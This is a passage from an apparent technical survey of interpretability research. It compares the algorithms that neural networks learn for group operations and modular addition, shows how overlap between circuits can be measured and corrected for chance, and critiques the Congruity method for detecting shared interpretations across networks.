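In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined another 100 networks trained on S₅ and found that both earlier accounts had identified real properties of the neurons. Each neuron used a single representation and was also roughly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must come from a *ρ-set*, a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For example, the standard representation of S₅ rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

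Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The number of neurons each representation needs explains the difference. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

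Wu and colleagues used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the trained networks. They built an idealised network from the explanation, calculated the margin between its score for the correct answer and its scores for the alternatives, and bounded how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds this bound on an input, the real network must answer it correctly. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The proofs took about a third as long as checking every input. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

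A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, because the bounds may have been too loose. But Stander and colleagues' interventions are weak evidence for cosets, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction.

The proofs also revealed real differences between the networks. Of the 100, 45 departed from the ρ-set circuit. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a direction that should have been the same for all neurons varied from neuron to neuron, and these networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights. Yet all 100 networks had both properties that the earlier papers described, so they all count as the same unless we require a complete ρ-set circuit, which only about half of them have.

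### One algorithm for every architecture

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description broad enough to cover the Clock, the Pizza and ordinary MLPs. The description is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, a number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and 5. If the remainder modulo 3 is 2, the number is in {2, 5, 8, 11, 14}. If the remainder modulo 5 is 3, it is in {3, 8, 13}. Only 8 is in both sets.

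Those two sets are cosets, but a prime modulus has no useful ones. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset* as a run of numbers that are close together on one frequency's circle. Modulo 7 at frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so {4, 1, 5} is an approximate coset. In their account, first-layer neurons are active on approximate cosets containing the correct answer, and combining several frequencies singles out that answer. Renumbering the inputs in circle order makes a frequency-2 neuron look like a frequency-1 neuron. After this renumbering, neurons from Clock, Pizza and MLP networks looked alike.

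The description was tested by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In MLPs with up to four layers, replacing every neuron with a sum of waves in a and waves in b usually preserved accuracy. Transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network has m frequencies chosen at random and its score for each answer is the sum of their cosines, McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least q, whenever

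m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and q = 0.95, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The numbers of frequencies in trained networks followed a similar logarithmic curve.

McCracken and colleagues treat networks as the same if they combine approximate cosets from a modest number of frequencies, and by this standard they find a universal algorithm. They report one exception, one-layer MLPs without trainable embeddings, which learn about n/2 frequencies. The researchers do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number so much. They conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up for every group, but for permutations they rely on the coset account, which gave no accuracy guarantee when Wu and colleagues tested it.

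In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the Clock–Pizza distinction using the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They took the first-layer neurons for one frequency and examined their inputs across all sums. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as they would if the network averaged two points on a circle. Adding the points' angles would have produced a circle instead. They concluded that the Clock does not arise in practice.

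A claimed difference between networks has become a dispute over how to explain the same networks. The discs are good evidence that the two networks are alike at this stage, but they do not by themselves explain the different outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured, with a distance irrelevance of 0.17 in one network and 0.85 in the other. The networks could share a first step and differ in later steps.

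*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules on addition modulo 31, also reports Clock-like outputs, with a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network. A good fit to the Clock formula would have been weaker evidence, because the formula's terms also explain 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores. The paper therefore tested whether adding the Pizza terms improved the fit. They raised the share of variance explained by at most 0.0012 in the trained networks, compared with 0.19 for the artificial Pizza scores. These results support the claim that the networks' outputs are Clock-like, regardless of the steps that produced them.

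### What a coarser description still predicts

Researchers can always find universality if they describe networks coarsely enough, because every network that solves the task fits the description "adds modulo 59". A coarser description is a discovery if it still predicts how the networks respond to interventions or where they make mistakes, but it hides a difference between them if it loses correct predictions that a finer description makes.

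Suppose several networks each use four frequencies for addition modulo 59. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 frequencies to choose from and 23,751 possible sets of four. These sets fall into 819 classes if two sets count as the same when a single renumbering of all inputs and outputs turns one into the other, and into one class if the choice of frequencies does not matter at all.

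We can recover everything lost in going from 23,751 to 819. If two networks differ only by a renumbering, the same renumbering converts the sums that one gets wrong after an intervention into the sums that the other gets wrong. Going from 819 to one loses differences in which sums networks get wrong, and these cannot be recovered. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the Pizza network, the circle's frequency determined which values of a − b the network got wrong. The description by McCracken and colleagues does not specify the frequencies, so it cannot predict these errors. However, it predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, which a description of one network's frequencies would not.

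The shape of the first-layer activations raises the same issue. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when an MLP receives its two inputs, a and b, separately, these activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. They still place both shapes in one class because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. In their model, each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b. The activations form a disc when the two waves have the same phase, or starting point, and a torus when the phases are independent.

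This difference can affect which sums are fragile. Wu and colleagues, drawing on work by Yip and colleagues, show that averaging over many neurons with equal phases gives the Pizza score, including the factor that depends on a − b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses ReLU networks with random, independent phases and proves that the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the networks become wider. Their average score depends only on a + b − c, so no pair is weak merely because its numbers are opposite each other. At least in these idealised networks, putting the disc and the torus in one class hides a difference in fragility that could be predicted from the phases.

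Accuracy on the task does not help choose the level of description. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* works for any choice of non-zero frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) likewise proves that three idealised networks, built from different combinations of cosine and square waves, all reach perfect accuracy as they widen. To distinguish them, a researcher would need another measure, such as the size of the correct answer's lead or how much that lead varies. The paper calculates both for each design.

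A unifying account can be more detailed than the accounts it unifies. Wu and colleagues reconciled the representation and coset accounts by adding detail about how the neurons fit together. This explained why networks prefer one four-dimensional representation to the other and provided accuracy guarantees that the coset account lacked. It also reduced the number of networks that fit the description from all 100 to 55.

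## Measuring overlap between sets of explanations and correcting for chance

Once a researcher has matched the parts of two networks and chosen a level of description, she can calculate how much their explanations overlap. Different ways of calculating overlap can give completely different results. To interpret any of these results, she also needs to know how highly one network scores against itself and how highly two unrelated networks score against each other.

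### What to count

Suppose network A has two valid circuits, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and network B has {1, 3} and {2, 4}, where matching parts have the same number. If we pool each network's circuits, both networks use parts 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the Jaccard index of the pooled parts is 1. But the networks have no circuit in common, so the index of the two sets of circuits is 0. If we instead compare circuits in pairs, each circuit in A shares one part with each circuit in B, out of three distinct parts, so the best and average scores are both 1/3.

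We can also compare how often a search returns each circuit. Suppose it returns each of a network's two circuits half the time. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here it is 1, the maximum, because this measure counts {1, 2} and {1, 3} as completely different. The *earth mover's distance* accounts for partial overlap by measuring how far we would have to move probability between circuits to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard index, the earth mover's distance here is 2/3.

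| Measure | Value in the example | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of pooled parts | 1 | The same parts are involved in the behaviour |
| Overlap of the sets of circuits | 0 | The same circuits are valid in both networks |
| Overlap of the best pair | 1/3 | Some circuit in A resembles some circuit in B |
| Overlap of the average pair | 1/3 | A circuit extracted from A usually resembles one extracted from B |
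| Distance between distributions | 1 or 2/3 | The search returns the same circuits equally often in both (if the distance is 0) |

Pooled overlap is the easiest of these measures to misread because it ignores which parts work together. It also tends to rise as the researcher collects more circuits, since the pool can grow to include most of the network.

Distributions over explanations can differ even when the sets of explanations are identical. If a search returns the first of two circuits 90% of the time in one network and 10% of the time in the other, the total variation distance is 0.8. One network may rely more on the first circuit, or the search may try connections in a different order in each network.

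Differences in size also lower the Jaccard index. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 500-edge circuit, their index is only 0.2. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also measured containment, the share of one circuit's edges that the other includes. In this example, the smaller circuit's containment in the larger one is 1.

### How much a network overlaps with itself

The upper reference point is the overlap between repeated extractions from a single network. In the example, two independent searches of network A return the same circuit half the time (an index of 1) and different circuits the other half (an index of 0). The average is 0.5, which is a fairer standard than 1 for judging the average overlap of 1/3 between the networks.

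The researcher has to keep duplicates when she calculates this average. If she compared only A's distinct circuits, the average would be 0 and A would look more like B than like itself. With duplicates included, the expected overlap between two networks cannot exceed the mean of their two within-network averages. (This is because the matrix of Jaccard indices for any collection of sets is positive semidefinite.)

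Published figures for overlap within a network vary widely, mostly because researchers changed different things between extractions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds for twelve combinations of model and task. The Pythia circuits discussed earlier, which were extracted from new prompts each time, averaged 0.39 to 0.80. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for different variants of the same task.

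In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once, including the ablation method and the score used to judge circuits. All the circuits came from GPT-2 small on a single task, identifying indirect objects. The average overlap was 0.14, and the median pair shared only 4% of their edges. Differences in circuit size explain some of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and the overlap between a circuit of each size cannot exceed 0.001.

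The repeats should vary whatever differed between the analyses of the two networks. If the researcher used the same method but different prompts for each network, she should repeat the extraction with new prompts. If two laboratories used different methods, the repeats should use both methods on one network, and the overlap may then be very low. In *CircuitKIT*'s tests, one method's circuit for identifying indirect objects was as faithful as other methods' circuits but contained none of the attention heads in the standard published circuit.

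The upper reference point can be too low if too much varies between searches. In one test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, a circuit found for one variant of a task had 39% faithfulness on another variant, while that variant's own circuit had 93%. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46. The model may handle the two variants differently. If so, 0.46 partly reflects a real difference in mechanism and understates how consistent the search is.

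### How much overlap chance produces

The lower reference point is the overlap we would expect if the circuits had no real correspondence. If two circuits each contain k edges chosen at random from N, they share k²/N edges on average. Two 100-edge circuits among 1,000 edges share 10, which gives a Jaccard index of 10/190, or about 0.05. The standard deviation is about 2.8 edges, so an overlap of 50 edges would seem to be overwhelming evidence of a common mechanism.

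But a search does not choose edges uniformly. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 edges are plausible candidates, because the rest carry almost no signal. Two 100-edge circuits drawn at random from those 200 edges share 50 on average, for an index of about 0.33. An overlap of 50 edges would then be no greater than chance predicts.

The gap can be much wider in a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and two random circuits of 200 edges drawn from all of these have an expected index of about 0.003. If only 500 edges were plausible candidates, the expected index would be 0.25, or higher still if the search favoured some of those 500 over others. Mahale notes that an average overlap of 0.14 is about 45 times the value expected under uniform chance, but rightly gives this comparison little weight.

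Chance overlap also depends on how much of the network a circuit keeps. If each circuit keeps a fraction f of the parts, the expected index is about f/(2 − f), which is 0.05 for a tenth of the parts, 0.33 for half and 0.82 for nine-tenths. Circuits made of whole components often keep a larger fraction than circuits made of single edges, so their scores need a larger correction.

One improvement is to draw random circuits that resemble the real ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested whether a group of attention heads mattered by comparing it with random groups that had the same number of heads in each layer. The same control works for overlap. One of Xu's small models has 128 heads, and its circuit for retrieving a code word consists of four of the 16 heads in the first layer. Two random sets of four heads share one head on average if both come from the same layer of 16, but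 0.125 if they come from all 128.

Xu also reports that six refits of this model used different heads for the same task. To compare these circuits, a researcher would first have to match the heads by role and apply the same matching to the random control.

Circuits for other tasks provide a stricter baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in the Gemma-2 models, circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily even when they were for different tasks. With EAP-IG as the search method, any two tasks had an index between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, except for two closely related tasks. An overlap of 0.6 between two circuits for the same task would therefore be unusually high if they were made of neurons, but not if they were made of components.

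The choice between these baselines depends on the claim. If the claim is that two networks share a mechanism for a particular task, their circuits for that task should overlap more than circuits for different tasks do. If the claim is only that the networks rely on the same general-purpose components, random circuits from the same layers are a fairer baseline, because that claim implies overlap between tasks.

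Comparisons with any baseline should use circuits of equal size. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved, then measured how often the statements for two circuits differed. Across all sizes, they differed for 73% of real pairs and 68% of random pairs, so the real circuits looked less consistent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% and 42%, so the real circuits looked more consistent. The result reversed because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges involve every component, so their statements are always the same.

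### Rescaling the score

*Cohen's kappa* applies a similar correction to agreement between two raters. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of prompts and have a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts about whether the answer was right, but their kappa was only 0.015. They had about the same accuracy but were mostly right on different prompts.

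For overlap between networks, we can replace the maximum of 1 with the overlap found within a network:

R = (J_between − J_chance) / (J_within − J_chance).

J_within is the mean of the two networks' own averages. R is 0 if the networks overlap no more than chance predicts and 1 if they overlap as much as repeated extractions from one network. For example, if J_between is 0.30, J_within is 0.60 and J_chance is 0.05, then R is 0.25/0.55, or 0.45.

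R depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If J_chance is 0.33 instead, because both searches favour the same plausible edges, R falls from 0.45 to −0.11.

A noisy search can also make networks look more alike. Suppose chance is still 0.05 and a careful search gives 0.90 within networks and 0.60 between them, so R is 0.65. A noisier search might give 0.10 within and 0.09 between, which raises R to 0.80. This higher R is weaker evidence of similarity, because the noisier search can barely distinguish any two networks. If J_within is only 0.02 above chance, an error of 0.01 in J_between changes R by 0.5. A researcher who reports R should therefore also report J_within, J_between and the chance level, with their uncertainty.

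### Picking the best of many pairs

These reference points apply when the researcher chose the comparison in advance. If she looks through many pairs and reports the best one, she needs a higher standard.

Suppose a researcher has 30 explanations for each of two networks, and any two unrelated explanations have a 0.1% chance of matching. If the 900 pairs were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. The pairs are not independent, because many explanations of one network differ only in a detail. If one of them matches an explanation of the other network, its near-copies probably do too. The expected number of false matches is 0.9 in either case, but when they come in clusters, the chance of finding any can be well below 59%.

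The more explanations the networks have, the easier it is to find a match. Two networks with 300 explanations each would give 90,000 pairs, and under the same assumptions at least one false match would be almost certain. Wider networks tend to have more explanations, so a researcher who counts any shared explanation as success could find more "universality" in larger models for this reason alone.

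Picking the best pair inflates partial overlap as well. Two 100-edge circuits drawn at random from 1,000 edges share 10 edges on average, but the best of 900 pairs will share about 20. The head stability scores described earlier have the same problem because they use the best match in each layer. So does any result where the researcher picked the best layer, threshold or search method after seeing the scores.

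The pairs depend on each other, so no simple formula gives the right correction. A researcher can instead remove the real correspondence from the data and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair, to see how high a score arises by chance.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) developed a procedure of this kind for comparing activations. They used it to test the hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that models' representations become more alike as the models become larger and more capable, even if one model processes images and the other text. Part of the evidence for this hypothesis was that similarity scores rise with scale.

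Gröger and colleagues point out that such scores can rise without any increase in real similarity. One cause is width. If two sets of activations are independent Gaussian noise with d dimensions, measured on n inputs, their linear CKA score is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.33 for 512 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. When they compared real vision models on a fixed set of images, the score needed to beat chance also rose with width. Width can inflate the score even when two models share a real signal.

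The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance.

The procedure corrects for both at once:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations in every layer, with one row per input. For a vision model and a language model, an input is an image and its caption.
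2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers, one from each model, and keep the highest score, T.
3. Shuffle the rows of one model's activations, using the same shuffle in all its layers. Most images now line up with unrelated captions.
4. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with K different shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
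6. Sort T and the K shuffled scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
7. Report the calibrated score, (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative. Also report the p-value, (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed T.

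Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large models' higher raw score is no evidence that they are more alike.

Step 4 repeats the search for the best pair of layers, so selection raises the shuffled scores as much as it raises the real score. Using one shuffle for all layers also preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which affects how high the maximum tends to be. In tests on random data, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models, while their full procedure did not.

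The calibrated score resembles R, but its upper reference point is 1, so it doesn't show how similar two refits of the same model would be. Its zero point is also strict, since only 5% of shuffled scores exceed τ. Gröger and colleagues found that subtracting the average shuffled score also worked. Dividing by the standard deviation as well was less reliable, because the shuffled scores can be skewed.

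### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
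| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions of all inputs after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which 10 inputs are closest to each input | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The claim that more capable models agree more about which inputs are neighbours held almost unchanged after the correction for chance. Chance has little effect on this measure. By the same formula as for random circuits, two unrelated models of any width would share an average of 10²/1,023 ≈ 0.1 of the ten neighbours of each input, or about 1%.

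Calibration left much less support for the claim that the overall geometry converges as capability grows. Gröger and colleagues say that this trend largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible. They also found that all 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance, both in their neighbours and in linear CKA, so there is still evidence that overall similarity exists.

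Calibration changed scores most for a version of CKA that considers only very close inputs and depends on their exact distances. Its raw scores were near 1, probably because each input counts as close only to itself in both models. After calibration the scores were about 0, and most pairs were not significantly similar.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and they call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "local". The neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways. It is local, while CKA covers all the inputs, and it ignores exact distances, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only one trend survived.

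To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. They built each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. They applied the same calibration, with 500 shuffles, to another 204 pairs of vision and language models, and every pair shared significantly more links than chance predicts. The overlap in links generally rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the overlap in neighbours.

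They then required the distances to agree too. Each shared link or neighbour counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t is a tolerance. A 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and almost zero when t is 0.01. At these three tolerances, the neighbour measure kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original score, and the tree measure kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%. Some decline was inevitable, because a smaller t can only lower the weights. It is more informative that the rise with model size also flattened, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

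The evidence about distances is good, and the same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. The evidence for global convergence is weaker because a minimum spanning tree partly reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The correlation of 0.968 may therefore be high partly because both measurements capture the same local agreement.

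None of these results show that the models share circuits, since different circuits can produce similar activations.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Shuffling individual inputs is valid only if they are interchangeable when no real correspondence exists. Moments in a recording are not interchangeable, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models of electrical brain activity (EEG) with each other and with vision and language models, using recordings of six people watching a television series. Shuffling would have destroyed the smoothness of the recordings and set the chance level too low, so they shifted one recording in time relative to the other, moving its end to the beginning. This kept each recording smooth while ensuring that the moments no longer matched.

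In one family of EEG models, the overlap in neighbours with a vision model rose with the size of the EEG model, but the time-shifted overlap rose at a similar rate. The overlap was still above chance in most of these comparisons, but the excess did not grow consistently with size. Waehner and colleagues also found that EEG models that captured more features of the signal were more similar to language models by CKA, but did not consistently share more neighbours with them. Gröger and colleagues found roughly the opposite, although 14 models and six people are too few to be conclusive. For language models, the equivalent precaution would be to shuffle whole passages instead of single tokens.

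A researcher could shuffle tasks to estimate how much overlap between circuits to expect by chance. She would extract circuits for several tasks from both networks, find the pair that overlaps most for each task, and average the scores. She would then reassign one network's tasks at random, so that circuits for subject–verb agreement in one network might be compared with circuits for addition in the other, and find the best pairs again. If she chose the matching between the networks' parts to increase the overlap, she would have to choose it again after every reassignment. Repeating the shuffle would give a null distribution that accounts for popular edges and for the number of circuits she searched through. She should keep circuit sizes equal across tasks, because otherwise two large circuits for the same task could overlap more simply because they are large.

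The test needs enough tasks to produce a small p-value. Three tasks have only six possible assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, whereas five tasks have 120 assignments and a minimum of 1/120. The test can also fail when the networks do share components. If both networks use the same components for every task, as the Gemma-2 results suggest can happen within one model, the overlap will be high for every assignment, including the real one. The researcher could then say that the networks share components, but not that they share a task-specific mechanism.

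## Testing for a shared interpretation without naming it

Most of the comparisons so far require known explanations, and researchers can collect only a few of the many that a language model probably has. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody has written it down. If the method works, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to any larger model that shares its interpretation.

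### Comparing the networks that fit an interpretation

Sun and Toneva start with an interpretation and consider all the networks it fits, whereas earlier sections started with a network and collected its explanations. They call a network an *implementation* of an interpretation if some permitted alignment map makes the interpretation a causal abstraction of the network, with outputs that match to within a tolerance η. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

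For example, two of the XOR formulas discussed earlier differ only in that one negates the other's intermediate values. If alignment maps are allowed to swap 0 and 1, every network that implements one formula also implements the other, so the formulas are equivalent. Two algorithms can fit the same network without being equivalent. The first XOR network passed the tests for two algorithms, but these are equivalent only if every other network that implements one also implements the other.

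This principle tells us when two interpretations are the same. It does not tell us which of a network's several interpretations to compare.

As with modular addition, whether two networks share an interpretation depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. Sun and Toneva prove that two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation if researchers may choose any level of detail, so they fix the level in advance. They also restrict the alignment maps, because unrestricted maps would make almost any two networks match.

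### Hausdorff distance and interpretive compression

Two sets of implementations will rarely be exactly equal, so Sun and Toneva measure how far apart they are. They define the distance between two implementations as the difference between their internal states on the task's inputs. To extend this to sets, they use the *Hausdorff distance*. For each member of either set, we find the distance to the nearest member of the other set, and the largest of these values is the Hausdorff distance:

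d_H(A, B) = max(maxₐ min_b d(a, b), max_b minₐ d(a, b)).

Suppose each implementation is a point on a line, with A = {0, 1, 10} and B = {0, 1}. The closest pair is 0 apart, because both sets contain 0. Every member of B is also in A, so each is at distance 0 from A. But 10 is 9 away from its nearest neighbour in B, so the Hausdorff distance is 9. A researcher who looked only at the closest pair would miss that A includes an implementation unlike any in B.

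A single unusual implementation can determine this distance. If A contained a million points near B and one at 10, the distance would still be 9, and a researcher who sampled from A would probably never find the point at 10.

The *interpretive compression* of an interpretation is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. It is 10 for A and 1 for B. A vague interpretation has high compression because it fits very different networks.

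### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. It needs a way to produce variants of a network that keep the same interpretation. For a pretrained model, Sun and Toneva do this by changing components that have no effect on the task. Their intuition, given in slides about the work, is that if two networks share an interpretation, suitable perturbations of one should make it look like the other.

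The algorithm also needs a distance between two networks' activations. Sun and Toneva find the linear map that best converts one network's activations into the other's, do the same in the opposite direction, and use the larger of the two errors as the distance. They only allow maps that don't lengthen any vector. Without a limit like this, a network with more activations than there are test inputs could perfectly match almost any other.

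Given two networks, h₁ and h₂, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the score s to 0.
2. Produce two variants of h₁, called F₁ and F₁*, and two variants of h₂, called F₂ and F₂*.
3. Add 1 to s if F₁ is at least as close to F₁* as it is to F₂.
4. Add 1 to s if F₂ is at least as close to F₂* as it is to F₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n rounds in total.
6. Return the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Here is a run with made-up distances and four rounds:

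| Round | F₁ to F₁* | F₂ to F₂* | F₁ to F₂ | Step 3 adds | Step 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 5, so s/n is 1.25 and the congruity is 0.75.

If both networks have the same implementations and the researcher samples them in the same way, F₁ is equally likely to be closer to F₂ or to F₁*. Each comparison then adds a point about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If the two sets of implementations are far apart, both comparisons add a point in every round, so s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

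### Separate sets can get a perfect score

Suppose perturbing h₁ barely changes its activations, so its variants form a tight cluster. Suppose also that the variants of h₂ all lie 5 away from this cluster, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, any two of them are √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07 apart. Step 3 always adds a point, because F₁ is almost 0 from F₁* and 5 from F₂. Step 4 never adds one, because F₂ is 7.07 from F₂* and 5 from F₁. So s/n is 1 and the congruity is 1, the highest possible score, although the two sets share no members and their Hausdorff distance is about 5.

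Fitting a linear map first does not prevent this. Suppose each variant has one activation per input, and all the variants share a pattern of activations with length 100. Each variant of h₂ also has its own pattern of length 5, perpendicular to the shared pattern and to the other variants' own patterns. After the best permitted fit, the distance is still 5 between a variant of h₂ and a variant with only the shared pattern, and about 7.07 between two variants of h₂.

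The algorithm adds the two comparisons together, so it cannot distinguish 100% in one direction and 0% in the other from 50% in both. A similarly lopsided result could occur whenever one network's variants are much more spread out than the other's. For example, a large model may have more components outside its circuit to perturb than a small one.

A researcher can avoid this by reporting the two results separately. She could also replace the score with 1 − |p₁ − ½| − |p₂ − ½|, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rounds in which steps 3 and 4, respectively, add a point. The new score is 0 in the example above and equals the congruity whenever p₁ and p₂ are both above or both below one half.

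The strength of the perturbations also affects the score. Suppose two networks are 4 units apart on a line, and the variants of each are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. The expected congruity is then 0.11. If stronger perturbations raise both standard deviations to 4, the expected congruity rises to 0.84, although the networks haven't changed. But two identical networks score 0 if the perturbations have no effect, because every comparison is a tie and ties add a point. Scores are therefore comparable only if the perturbations are comparable too, and a researcher should choose the perturbation strength before seeing the results.

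### What the proofs establish

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds meant to connect distances between activations with distances between interpretations. By the upper bound, the Hausdorff distance between two sets of implementations is at most the sum of their compressions, the distance between the two networks' activations, and some error terms.

The argument is that any implementation of one interpretation is at most one diameter away from h₁, and h₁ is close to an implementation of the other. For the points on a line, the two diameters and the distance between the closest pair add up to 10 + 1 + 0 = 11, while the true Hausdorff distance is 9. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if both compressions are small. But researchers usually want short interpretations that fit many different networks, and these have large compressions.

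The upper bound relies on several assumptions:

- The two networks' outputs differ by at most Δ.
- The distance between implementations depends only on a measurable part of their internal states, which the recorded activations determine to within ω.
- The architecture of h₁ can implement both interpretations, and at least one of its implementations of the second has activations that meet the next condition.
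- Each layer's activations are a linear function of the network's outputs, and the outputs a linear function of the activations, to within δ₁ for h₁ and δ₂ for h₂.

The early layers of a language model probably satisfy the last assumption only if the permitted error is large, because they contain much information that the outputs do not reveal.

The lower bound is supposed to show that very different activations imply different interpretations. If d is the distance between the networks' activations and L limits how much a change in a circuit can change its activations, the Hausdorff distance is at least

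(d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (L + 1).

However, a lemma in the same paper proves that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. If both networks' activations are almost linear functions of their outputs, and their outputs almost agree, their activations must almost agree too. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the lower bound on the distance is never above zero and adds no information.

A third result gives a lower bound on how often step 3 of the algorithm adds a point, but the printed version can't be right. It allows a tolerance to grow without limit, which would mean that step 3 always adds a point, even when the two sets are identical. In that case, step 3 should add a point only half the time. The proof seems to work only if the distance between the sets exceeds the compression by at least twice the tolerance.

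With that correction, the result supports the claim that interpretations get a low congruity when their implementations are far apart. It doesn't support the claim that a high congruity means a shared interpretation, and the example with perpendicular directions is a counterexample. The case for using Congruity therefore depends mainly on how well it performs in experiments.

### Six algorithms with known differences

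In the best of these experiments, Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm they had built into each network. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, while another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The two that don't sort look for duplicates by comparing or counting numbers. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

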